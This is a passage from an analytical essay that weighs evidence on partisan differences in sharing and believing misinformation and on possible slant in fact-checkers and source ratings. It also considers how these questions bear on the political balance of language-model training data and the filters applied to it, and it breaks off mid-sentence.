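Renault and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that Republicans post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", Democrats wrote more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the platform. The other is that Democrats write most of the notes and target their opponents. If so, the researchers reason, the bridging algorithm should reject many of the notes on Republican posts, and the imbalance should be smaller among published notes than among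 proposed ones, but it was larger.

From this they conclude that the asymmetry "cannot be attributed to political bias on the part of raters". That is somewhat too strong, because the algorithm can block unfair notes but can't make up for notes that nobody wrote. Suppose each side posts 1,000 misleading claims, and volunteers write sound notes on 400 of the right's and 200 of the left's. Every note deserves to pass, so the right ends up with twice as many flagged posts. The base rates are equal, but the true positive rates, as described in the previous section, are 40% for the right and 20% for the left.

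The growing imbalance is good evidence against careless flagging by Democrats as the cause, but diligent flagging could still explain it. If Democrats had more volunteers who were better at finding sources, they would propose more notes and get more of them accepted. The article concludes that the contributors' politics can't explain the result, but it doesn't report how many lean each way.

Visibility could also affect which posts get notes, since a false post that millions of people see is more likely to attract one. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of short statements by researchers, Sander van der Linden points to evidence that X has given right-wing accounts extra reach. Przemyslaw Grabowicz suggests in the same collection that the notes might instead favour right-wing views, since right-wing users are more active in political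 polls on X, but he hasn't tested this.

The direction of the result therefore seems solid, but the exact ratio is less certain. It falls to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one of their two main methods for inferring party. It also varies by topic. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts about health, 73.3% about politics, 68.8% about science and 63.7% about the economy. That is about 4.5 Republican posts for every Democratic one on health, and about 1.8 on the economy. A neutral filter would probably produce quite different gaps in removal between the two sides on medical and economic pages, so an auditor can't assume a single base-rate difference for all political text.

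### The right, populism or the United States?

If conservatism itself led people to share falsehoods, a similar gap should appear wherever there are conservatives. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) compared 3.4 million tweets posted between 2016 and early 2022 by members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments. It counted a link as untrustworthy if the site scored below 60 out of 100 with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

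| Country | Main conservative party | Main party to its left | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans, 3.86% | Democrats, 0.43% | 9.1 | 3.44 points |
| Germany | CDU/CSU, 0.18% | SPD, 0.03% | 6.3 | 0.15 points |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives, 0.25% | Labour, 0.05% | 4.7 | 0.19 points |

The ratios look broadly similar, but the removal gap depends on the difference between the parties' shares of untrustworthy links. A filter that catches 80% of untrustworthy links and wrongly removes 5% of the rest would produce a gap of about 2.6 percentage points between the US parties and 0.1 points between the German ones. The German and British ratios are also based on very few untrustworthy links, so they could easily have been higher or lower.

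The American gap grew between 2016–18 and 2020–22, as the untrustworthy share of Republicans' links rose from 2.4% to 5.5% while the Democrats' share stayed at 0.4%. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) takes the comparison with Europe as evidence that conservatism is not in itself associated with unreliable sources. That seems right, although the contrast depends on the measure. By average NewsGuard score, Republicans' links were slightly better than British Conservatives' in 2016–18 (89.9 against 89.1) and fell behind only later.

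Germany's far-right party, the AfD, looks more like the Republicans, with about 6.4% of its links in 2020–22 leading to untrustworthy sites. Lasser and colleagues found that the extreme left in Germany also linked to such sites more than the centre did, which suggests that hostility to established institutions might matter more than being on the left or right.

Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *When Do Parties Lie?*, tested this idea on 177 parties in 26 countries, using tweets by 8,198 members of parliament from 2017 to 2022. They gave each party a factuality score between 0 and 1, based on the ratings of the sites its politicians linked to. They then estimated how the score depends on a party's populism (how far it sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite) and on its left–right position. Leaving out the adjustments for country and party organisation, the model is roughly:

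factuality = a·populism + b·right + c·(populism × right)

Only *c* was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was negative. The effect of moving to the right is *b* + *c*·populism, so left–right position made no measurable difference among parties with no populist rhetoric. Among populist parties, those further right linked to less factual sites. Left-wing populists linked to sites no less factual than those mainstream parties linked to, although the German data had suggested otherwise.

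These studies suggest, with some reservations, that misinformation is most associated with parties that are both right-wing and populist. The left–right scale measures economic policy, so a party with moderate economics and hardline views on immigration can score near the centre. When Törnberg and Chueri grouped parties by family, the radical right had the lowest scores, but its difference from ordinary conservative parties was not statistically significant. The data also include the pandemic.

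The finding helps explain why the American gap is so visible. In multiparty systems, right-wing populists often have their own party, and the main conservative party can distance itself from them. In the United States, populists and other conservatives both belong to the Republican Party, so a two-sided scale counts the populists' links as those of the whole right.

### Who believes false claims?

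People sometimes share things they don't believe and believe many things they never share, so Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond measured belief directly in a study of 1,204 American adults from January to June 2019. Every two weeks, according to Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), the researchers picked 10 true and 10 false political stories that had gone viral and asked participants to judge a statement based on each. A separate group said which side each statement would help if it were true.

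Liberals and conservatives both tended to believe statements that helped their side. However, the true statements more often helped liberals (65%, versus 10% that helped conservatives), while the false ones more often helped conservatives (46%, versus 23% that helped liberals).

That imbalance alone can make one side look much worse at telling truth from falsehood. For example, a group of liberals and a group of conservatives might have no ability to recognise the truth, and each believe 60% of claims that help their own side, 45% of neutral claims and 30% of claims that help the other side. Given Garrett and Bond's mix of stories, the liberals would believe 53% of the true statements and 42% of the false ones, while the conservatives would believe 37% and 48%. The liberals would appear better informed, although the groups differ only in which side they favour.

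In the real data, conservatives were still slightly more likely to hold false beliefs after the researchers adjusted for the mix of stories. Conservatives were also more inclined to call any statement true. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found that Democrats leaned slightly towards calling items false.

Other studies also suggest that the supply of stories matters. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation about Covid-19. In the US sample of *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, conservatism no longer predicted false beliefs once the analysis included trust in conservative and liberal news outlets. People choose which outlets to trust, so this result doesn't prove that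 the outlets caused the beliefs, but it makes it less likely that conservatives are simply more gullible.

### Is partisan bias symmetrical?

Psychologists have argued for years about whether conservatives are more biased than liberals in judging evidence. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2017) combined experiments in which people judged two versions of the same information, only one of which suited their politics. For example, participants might rate the methods of a study on capital punishment, with only its conclusion changed. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the average effect was 0.248 for liberals and 0.247 for conservatives. The published version covers 51 experiments and more than 18,000 participants.

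Baron and Jost's *False Equivalence* (2019) rejects the conclusion on two main grounds. First, researchers had chosen the issues in the original experiments for other purposes, in ways that tended to hide differences between the sides. Second, it can be rational to judge new information by existing beliefs. For example, a doctor who reads that smoking prevents lung cancer has good reason to suspect the study's methods.

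Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied with seven co-authors. Most of the experiments were not designed to compare liberals with conservatives, they argue, which makes it less likely that researchers steered the results towards either answer. On rationality, they appeal to Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

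Prior beliefs belong in the first term. Someone who also uses them to judge the strength of the evidence counts them twice, and in the extreme case could never learn that they were wrong. Ditto and his co-authors therefore included only experiments in which participants judged the information itself, and left out those that measured only participants' general opinions afterwards.

The reply works against people who judge evidence solely by its conclusion, but less well against the doctor, who is right to have some doubts about a study with a surprising result. It is hard to tell from the experiments how much doubt is too much, because their materials usually have no correct rating for comparison.

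Much of this dispute, however, doesn't matter for base rates. The experiments give both sides the same information, so they are designed to remove any difference in what each side normally sees. As the two imaginary groups above illustrate, equally biased groups can still differ greatly in how many false beliefs they hold. Arguing from symmetrical bias that a neutral filter should remove equal shares of left-leaning and right-leaning text confuses how people judge claims with how many false claims are in circulation.

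Results also depend on which claims researchers choose. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, reanalysed an earlier experiment that had used 24 headlines and found Democrats better at recognising fake news. In 500 random draws of 16 of those headlines, Democrats had a significant advantage only 49.2% of the time. With a slightly different choice of headlines, the original researchers could easily have reported no difference.

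Clemm von Hohenberg sampled 80 news items at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, and showed each of 1,393 Americans eight of them. On a scale from 0 to 6, extreme liberals rated true items 1.13 points more accurate than false ones, while extreme conservatives rated them 0.6 points more accurate. But liberals were more swayed by whether an item suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear in politically balanced subsets of the items, so they seem to arise largely because false items in circulation suited conservatives more often. Even this random sample depended on which claims the fact-checking sites had chosen to check.

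Some experiments even point the other way. In two experiments from *The Misleading count*, US Republicans and British Conservatives were less willing than their opponents to share the posts they were shown. These experiments show how people respond to particular posts, but they can't establish how often each side shares falsehoods outside the laboratory.

### From shared links to training text

Most of the sharing studies rate whole sites, so they count some accurate pages as unreliable. Törnberg and Chueri checked 250 articles by hand and found that most, but not all, of those from low-factuality outlets were misleading or false. Some lists of low-quality sites also include sites for reasons other than inaccuracy. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020), in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, studied 15,056 Twitter accounts in June 2017, using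 a list that included sites labelled "extreme bias" and "hate speech". About 40% of the tweets they counted as linking to low-quality sites linked to sites labelled "extreme bias", and 6% to sites labelled "fake news". A researcher who uses such a list to test whether one side is less accurate has partly assumed that strong opinions are inaccurate.

Nikolov and colleagues found that strongly partisan users on both sides shared more from these sites than moderates did, and that the association was stronger on the right. They studied only users who had shared at least one low-quality link, which excluded 30% of active left-leaning users and 5% of right-leaning ones, so their method probably understates the difference between the sides. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of 139 news stories in which people at both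 ideological extremes were also more likely to believe the false ones.

A small number of accounts also share most of the misinformation. In Jackson's collection, van der Linden describes these "supersharers" as more likely to be older and Republican. They can't explain the whole partisan gap, since Mosleh and colleagues found a fourfold difference between the median users of each group. But totals such as the number of flagged posts are a poor guide to how a typical conservative behaves. Mosleh's co-author David Rand also warns that even politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general.

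The pattern could also change. Reason notes that false claims of a stolen election naturally attracted Trump's supporters in 2020, whereas after 2016 Democrats had more cause to share dubious explanations for their defeat. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, which models two competing sides mathematically, suggests more generally that the less popular side is more likely to resort to misinformation, whatever its ideology. The flagged posts in Renault and colleagues' study end in June 2024, before Trump returned to office. Updating the work on politicians' links is difficult because X no longer gives researchers the access that Törnberg and Chueri relied on.

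Sharing studies also count a story every time somebody posts it, which makes it harder for a developer to use them to predict a filter's removal gap. The Olmo 3 team deleted duplicate pages, so a false article that 50,000 people shared might appear in its training data once. An obscure site that publishes 200 false pages a day would hardly register on social media but could supply thousands of pages to a web crawl. The base-rate difference could therefore be much smaller among web pages than among shared links if the right's falsehoods are concentrated in a few viral stories, or larger if they come from many little-read sites. To find out, someone would have to sample political pages from the crawl and check whether they are true.

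## Are fact-checkers and source ratings themselves slanted?

Most of the studies of who shares misinformation relied on fact-checkers or rating companies to decide what counted as unreliable. Developers and auditors often get reference labels for political text from the same groups. If these groups' judgments lean left, part of the measured base-rate difference is label bias, and a filter trained on those judgments will copy that bias.

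Slant could enter when fact-checkers choose which claims to check, when they rate those claims, or when somebody turns the ratings into a score for a politician or a website. There is little evidence of slant in how American fact-checkers rate clear factual claims. It is harder to tell whether their choice of claims is slanted, because nobody has a representative sample of the claims they passed over.

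### What a tally of verdicts can show

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for false claims it also finds ridiculous. The political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted its ratings from January 2010 to January 2011 for Smart Politics (2011). PolitiFact had checked 191 statements by current and former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones, but it rated 39% of the Republican statements "False" or "Pants on Fire", compared with 12% of the Democratic statements.

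Ostermeier suspected selection bias, partly because PolitiFact's editor, Bill Adair, had said that "we choose to check things we are curious about". *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) quotes the conservative writer Mark Hemingway, who wrote that either Republicans lie more than three times as often as Democrats or PolitiFact is engaging in "a great deal of selection bias".

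Both could be true in part. Suppose that PolitiFact's ratings are correct, and write the number of false claims per accurate claim as odds. Then for each party:

odds among checked claims = odds among all claims × (chance of checking a false claim / chance of checking an accurate one)

In Ostermeier's data, the odds that a rated claim was false are 74 to 117 for Republicans and 22 to 157 for Democrats, so the Republican odds are about 4.5 times as high. If both parties made false claims equally often, PolitiFact's preference for checking false claims over accurate ones must have been about 4.5 times as strong for Republicans. If its preference was the same for both parties, the odds of a Republican claim being false really were about 4.5 times as high. The tally gives only the product of these two factors, so it also fits any combination in between.

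Other tallies have the same limitation. George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs found that in 100 checks from 2013, PolitiFact rated 32% of Republican claims and 11% of Democratic ones "False" or worse, according to Poynter's *Study*. NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025), from a conservative media watchdog, counted ratings of politicians and officials from January to October 2025. PolitiFact rated 110 of 130 Republican statements "Mostly False" or worse (85%), compared with 13 of 45 Democratic ones (29%). Donald Trump accounts for 50 of the 110, but without him the Republican figure is still 79%.

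The imbalance is therefore large, persistent and not just about Trump. NewsBusters concludes that PolitiFact is partisan, but the imbalance alone doesn't show that. MinnPost (2011) pointed out that to prove selection bias, a critic would have to show that PolitiFact pursued Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones. NewsBusters offers one such comparison: PolitiFact rated Trump "False" for calling the New York politician Zohran Mamdani a communist, but according to NewsBusters it doesn't check Democrats who call Trump a fascist. One pair proves little, since fact-checkers have to skip most of what politicians say, but a few hundred pairs chosen by a fixed rule would be much better evidence than any percentage measuring the imbalance.

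Lucas Graves, who studied fact-checkers at work, argues in the Columbia Journalism Review that their ratings are a poor measure of a party's average honesty but a fairly good way to find politicians who repeatedly say outlandish things. He reasons that fact-checkers skip obvious truths, try to avoid opinions, and are drawn to claims that stand out. His example is the Republican Michele Bachmann, whose first 13 checked statements all received "False" or "Pants on Fire". He seems right about individuals with records that extreme, but comparing the parties' extremes still requires assuming that fact-checkers would pursue an outlandish Democrat just as eagerly.

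Adair used to stay out of this argument, saying that PolitiFact's staff were "journalists, not social scientists". He now argues that Republicans lie more, though he told the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy that it isn't the fact-checkers' job to keep saying so. He may well have drawn this conclusion from his fact-checking. But a fact-checker who expects more falsehoods from one party could reasonably scrutinize that party more closely, and would then find more falsehoods there even if the expectation were wrong.

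### Does party affect who gets checked?

In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the majority it never checked. They then compared Republicans and Democrats with similar news coverage, leadership roles, social media activity and quality of shared links. Prominent members were checked significantly more often, but party made no significant difference. Leaders received about two more checks a year than other members. A fifth of the members received 90% of all checks, and Bernie Sanders alone received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

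This is good evidence against the simple charge that PolitiFact singles out Republicans because they are Republicans, although the estimate isn't very precise. The average member received 0.38 checks a year, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of being a Republican runs from 0.09 fewer checks to 0.16 more, so an increase of about 40% of that average can't be ruled out.

It also doesn't answer Ostermeier's criticism, because the two parties in that analysis had almost equal numbers of checks. A fact-checker who picked ten dubious statements by a Republican and ten ordinary ones by a Democrat would pass this test. Greene and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers' selection is unlikely to bias measures built on their verdicts, but they counted checks per politician and did not examine which statements PolitiFact chose.

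In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), Chuai, Zhao and colleagues searched 35,014 fact-checked statements for the names of 3,703 politicians. PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had checked the statements between 2008 and 2023. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans.

This finding concerns who is mentioned in a statement, not who made it, so it doesn't show that fact-checkers catch Democrats lying more often. For example, the data includes a false claim that John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, rigged opinion polls. It counts as a false statement that mentions a Democrat, although it attacks him. False attacks on Democrats by Republicans would raise the first percentage and also count as Republican falsehoods in a tally like Ostermeier's, so the two results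 are compatible. Chuai and colleagues checked the tone of the statements by counting words associated with contempt, anger and disgust. On average, false statements were slightly more hostile to Democrats than to Republicans, and true statements were the reverse.

The percentages are also changes in odds, so they slightly overstate the difference in how often the parties are mentioned. If 10% of true statements mentioned a Democrat, an 88.1% increase in the odds would mean that about 17% of false ones did, which is 73% more. We also can't tell from the data whether fact-checkers prefer to check false claims that help Republicans or whether more of those claims circulate. Chuai and colleagues say that separating the two would probably require a representative sample of all circulating misinformation.

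### What would an impartial fact-checker find?

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois try to infer fact-checkers' motives from what they publish. By their count, PolitiFact rated 69% of about 2,200 Republican statements half true or worse between January 2009 and January 2013, compared with 56% of about 1,200 Democratic ones. They ask which motives would lead a fact-checker to check one party more often and also report a higher share of falsehoods for that party.

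In their model, two politicians, L and R, argue about an issue on which at least one of them has a true fact to cite. A politician without a true fact can admit it and lose, or invent one. If both cite facts, the fact-checker investigates one of the facts and tells voters whether it is true. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost".

An impartial lie-seeker wants only to catch as many false claims as possible. It seems obvious that this fact-checker would find more of them on the side with the weaker case, but in the model that can't last. If R's claims were more likely to be false, the fact-checker would check only R. R would then stop inventing facts, and the fact-checker would do better by switching to L. Behaviour settles down only when both sides' claims are equally likely to be false:

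q_R · f_R = q_L · f_L

q is the chance that a politician lacks a true fact, and f is the chance that a politician who lacks one makes something up. R may lack true facts more often, but if so, R makes something up less often when it lacks them.

A mildly biased fact-checker also wants to catch falsehoods, but cares more about catching those from one side. If catching a falsehood from L is worth v times as much as catching one from R, the condition becomes q_R · f_R = v · q_L · f_L. With v = 2, R's claims end up false twice as often as L's, because the threat of exposure deters L. A strongly biased fact-checker wants to expose R's falsehoods and confirm L's true claims.

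The table shows the results of the model's formulas for an example in which R lacks a true fact on 60% of issues, L lacks one on 20%, and the shame cost is a tenth of the value of winning.

| What the fact-checker wants | Checks that go to R | R's claims that are false | L's claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch falsehoods from either side | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| To catch falsehoods, with L's worth twice as much | 63% | 50% | 25% |
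| To catch falsehoods, with R's worth twice as much | 77% | 20% | 40% |
| To expose R's falsehoods and confirm L's true claims (worth 0.6 as much) | 67% | 43% | 29% |

PolitiFact checks Republicans more often and finds more falsehoods among their claims, a pattern that resembles the second and fourth rows. According to the model, PolitiFact is therefore biased, either strongly in favour of Democrats or mildly against them. A strong bias in favour of Republicans can't produce this pattern. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois suggest that a mild bias against Democrats could arise because the readers of fact-checks lean left and hear more Democratic claims.

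They also state that a strong bias towards Democrats could explain the record even if Democrats lacked true facts as often as Republicans did, but their own conditions contradict this. The value of confirming one of L's claims has to be at least q_L/(1 − q_R) and less than q_R/(1 − q_L), which is possible only if q_R is larger than q_L. Both explanations that fit the record therefore assume that Republicans lack a true fact more often than Democrats do.

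The case against PolitiFact's impartiality assumes that fact-checking deters politicians from lying. If politicians ignore fact-checkers, an impartial fact-checker looking for lies will keep going where the lies are, which also matches PolitiFact's record. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois cite studies in which fact-checking did discipline politicians, but by NewsBusters' count Trump had collected 219 "Pants on Fire" ratings by November 2025, so it evidently doesn't deter everyone. The model is more convincing as a warning that opposite biases can produce the same tally than as proof that PolitiFact is biased.

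### Do fact-checkers agree on the same claim?

If fact-checkers' politics determined their ratings, different fact-checkers might disagree about the same statement. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements that Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated half true or worse, and found 77.4% of them in The Washington Post's database of his false or misleading claims. Where both organisations had graded how bad a statement was, the grades were only moderately correlated (0.45, where 1 is a perfect match). For example, the Post gave its worst rating to Trump's boast that he had won environmental awards, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had received an award for donating land.

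Markowitz and colleagues report that the fact-checkers almost always agreed on whether a statement was true or false. Only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had also checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact on any of them.

The comparison with the Post is weaker than it looks because the database held only statements that the Post considered false or misleading. If the Post had checked one of PolitiFact's 513 statements and found it true, the statement would have been missing from the database, and the researchers would have counted it as unchecked. The comparisons with Snopes and FactCheck.org could reveal disagreement in either direction, but they cover few statements. Almost all of this evidence also concerns one politician. For Joe Biden's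 first 100 days, the researchers had only 11 PolitiFact statements to look up and found six in the Post's database.

Even if fact-checkers agreed on every claim, they could still share a slant. Two fact-checkers who each independently get 10% of claims wrong will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they get the same 10% wrong, they will agree on every claim. High agreement therefore shows that fact-checkers make few mistakes separately, but they could still make many of the same mistakes because they consult the same experts or vote the same way.

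Agreement across political lines is more informative. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois cite earlier work by Louis-Sidois, who found that fact-checkers share the political leaning of their media outlets but generally agree when they evaluate the same claim. This suggests that politics influences which claims they choose more than how they rate them. Panels of laypeople from both parties offer another check on the experts.

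Some conservative critics attack the ratings directly, as Human Events did when it went through several PolitiFact analyses and argued that they rated true claims as false. Reading the analyses is the right way to find bad ratings, but critics who pick their own examples can't show how common such ratings are. Markowitz and colleagues drew ten of the Trump statements at random and checked them without consulting any published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight statements, and three agreed on the other two. Their answers supported the published verdicts, but ten statements are far too few to detect a modest slant.

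Slant could also appear in the wording of fact-checks. Poynter, which owns PolitiFact, reported on an analysis of about 10,000 PolitiFact articles by researchers at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University. A computer model predicted each speaker's party from the language of the article and was right 58% of the time. PolitiFact had published 1.4 times as many articles about Republicans, so always guessing "Republican" would have done about as well. One of the researchers, Noah Smith, cautioned that there might be nothing to find, or their tools might be too weak to find it.

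### Can political claims be checked at all?

Uscinski and Butler argue that fact-checkers who treat political facts as beyond debate can only see a politician's disagreement as a lie. Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, which found that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that they are needed as long as politicians practise unambiguous deception. Uscinski questioned what this agreement proves and answered that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes.

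If several fact-checkers agree that a tax cut failed to create jobs, they may all have trusted the same economists. An auditor could reduce this problem by leaving causal claims and predictions out of the reference labels.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, extend the critique to researchers who rely on verdicts from fact-checkers and rating agencies. They argue that when researchers find that a group believes more misinformation, the group may only believe more of what the researchers find objectionable. They recommend describing material as "disputed by fact-checkers", or as coming from outlets that rating agencies disfavour, unless someone can show that it is false. This is good advice for anyone labelling training data, because the label then records what somebody measured.

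Uscinski and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. People often believe such claims because they haven't seen the evidence. Someone who never looks at unemployment figures could easily believe that the US rate was 25% in 2019.

### From verdicts to scores

PolitiFact adds up its ratings for each politician, but the totals cover only the statements it chose to rate. They therefore differ from the statistics on the back of a baseball card, which Adair compared them to, because those include all of a player's turns at bat.

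The result for the same 370 statements also depends on where one draws the line between true and false. Smart Politics counted only the two worst ratings as false, which gave 39% and 12%, a ratio of about three to one. Adding the next category, "Barely True", gives 53% and 25%, or about two to one. If "Half True" counts as false too, the figures are 69% and 58%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois include half-true statements, which helps explain why their gap between the parties looks much smaller than Ostermeier's.

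Source ratings involve similar choices. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and the researchers conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others.

A developer who blocks sites needs a cutoff as well as a ranking, and the rating sets differ more on which sites fall below a cutoff than on how they rank sites. NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 is 0.6 on the common scale that Lin and colleagues used. Two sites fall on different sides of 0.6 depending on the rater. The Chicago Tribune scores 0.92 with NewsGuard but 0.58 with a group of professional fact-checkers, and Fox News scores 0.57 with NewsGuard but 0.61 with Ad Fontes Media, another rating company. Media Bias/Fact Check, a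 rating site, gives Fox News and the left-wing site Raw Story the same score, 0.58. Yet the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, includes only Fox News, so a developer who used it as a blocklist would still keep Raw Story. These examples are too few to establish that any set is slanted overall, but they show that a developer's choice of set can determine whether a site is blocked.

A high correlation between two sets of ratings is also weak evidence that neither is slanted. Two sets could be identical except that one scores every right-leaning site 0.1 lower. If half the sites lean right, political lean is unrelated to quality, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the two sets would still correlate at 0.98. But with a cutoff of 0.6, the slanted set would exclude every right-leaning site that deserved a score between 0.6 and 0.7.

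Lin and colleagues combined the sets of ratings into a single score by estimating the missing values and extracting what the sets had in common. This reduces the influence of any one rater's bias, but they acknowledge that biases shared by all the sets remain. Some of the ratings also measure how unbiased a site is, so an accurate site with strong opinions could lose points, as it could on the list Nikolov and colleagues used.

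### Source ratings in chatbots

Source ratings can influence a model's training through blocklists, and they now also accompany its answers. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its paid browser extension would display its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, the subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. The extension does not change the chatbot's answer, and the reader can ignore the score.

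The rating has more effect in the chatbot that NewsGuard (2026) launched in June. The company has rated more than 36,000 sources, and the chatbot draws only on the 12,000 rated generally reliable, so a site just below the cutoff can't contribute to any answer. The chatbot also uses a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims that NewsGuard's journalists have debunked, so their choice of which claims to debunk matters here, as it does at PolitiFact.

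NewsGuard describes its nine rating criteria as apolitical and says that the 12,000 sites include opinion sites from across the political spectrum. Outsiders can't easily publish a test of this. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five of its ratings as examples, and they had to leave its scores out of their combined measure. A proper test would need the list of excluded sites, sorted by political leaning, and a random sample of articles from sites just above and just below the cutoff.

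## Do training-data filters remove more text from one side?

Researchers know little about the political effects of quality and toxicity filters. These filters discard far more text than blocking sites by their ratings does, and without a record of which sites were lost and why. Researchers have measured how much left-leaning and right-leaning text ends up in several training sets, and whose writing some older filters discarded. But the balance of a training set also depends on what text was available before filtering, and many publishers have started to withdraw theirs.

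### Text that never reaches a filter

Publishers can ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked these files for 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The share varied greatly with the outlets' Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

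| Outlets rated as | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed in factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low in factual reporting | 3.7% |

The crawler could therefore collect text from 804 of 1,000 left-leaning outlets and 959 of 1,000 right-leaning outlets. On these figures, publishers' own choices withhold more left-leaning than right-leaning news before the developer filters anything.

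However, Media Bias/Fact Check supplied both the political and the factual scores. If it tends to give opinionated outlets lower factual scores, the neutral outlets and the highly factual ones will largely be the same, and the table will show one pattern twice. The table also doesn't group outlets by both scores at once, so we can't tell whether accurate right-leaning outlets block the crawler as often as accurate left-leaning ones.

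Bouchaud and Ramaciotti find almost no difference between left and right when they measure politics another way. They scored about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. OpenAI's crawler was blocked by 7.3% of sites with strongly Democratic audiences, 7.0% of those with strongly Republican audiences and 18.5% of the rest. This measure covers many sites that aren't news outlets, which may partly explain why the two results differ. On both measures, sites in the political centre are the most likely to block crawlers.

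*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also found a difference by factuality. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Such blocking can change base rates considerably. Suppose a crawler starts with 900 highly factual outlets and 100 low-factual ones, all of the same size. At the rates in the table, about 401 highly factual and 96 low-factual outlets would remain, raising the low-factual share from 10% to 19%. An auditor therefore needs the base rates for the text developers collected, which may differ from those on the web.

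Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for changes in FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. These percentages presumably have different denominators, since hyperpartisan news is unlikely to make up more than a third of a general web dataset. By the audience measure, the hyperpartisan share rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. In their discussion, however, they report growth of 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with either set of figures. The direction of the change is consistent, but its size is uncertain, and they don't claim that blocking caused it.

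Blocking works only if crawlers obey a site's robots.txt file, and it doesn't delete pages that Common Crawl collected earlier. Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and the Washington Post, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block others. Two developers may therefore start with different political mixes of text even if they use identical filters.

### What ends up in training sets

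Ceron and colleagues measured the mix after filtering. They drew random samples from training sets, excluding code and mathematics, and labelled them with the language-model method described in the first section. The sets included Dolma3 and Dolmino3, used in the main and later parts of Olmo 3's pre-training, which produces the base model. They also included two older datasets, RefinedWeb and the Pile, used to train the Falcon 2 and Pythia model families respectively.

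| Training set | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference comparisons | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six sets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling method misses more left-leaning text than right-leaning text. Adjusting for the detection rates in the two validation sets would raise Dolma3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 1.9 or 2.3, depending on the set. That adjustment ignores neutral documents that the method mislabels as political. About 94% of Dolma3 is neutral, so if the method mislabelled 1% of those documents, they would make up roughly a sixth of all documents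 labelled left or right.

Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to 94 news outlets and again found more documents from left-leaning outlets. This result is weaker support than it seems because 74 of the 94 outlets leaned left, and the check covered only documents that the language models had already labelled left or right.

None of these ratios shows what a filter did. A filter changes the ratio as follows:

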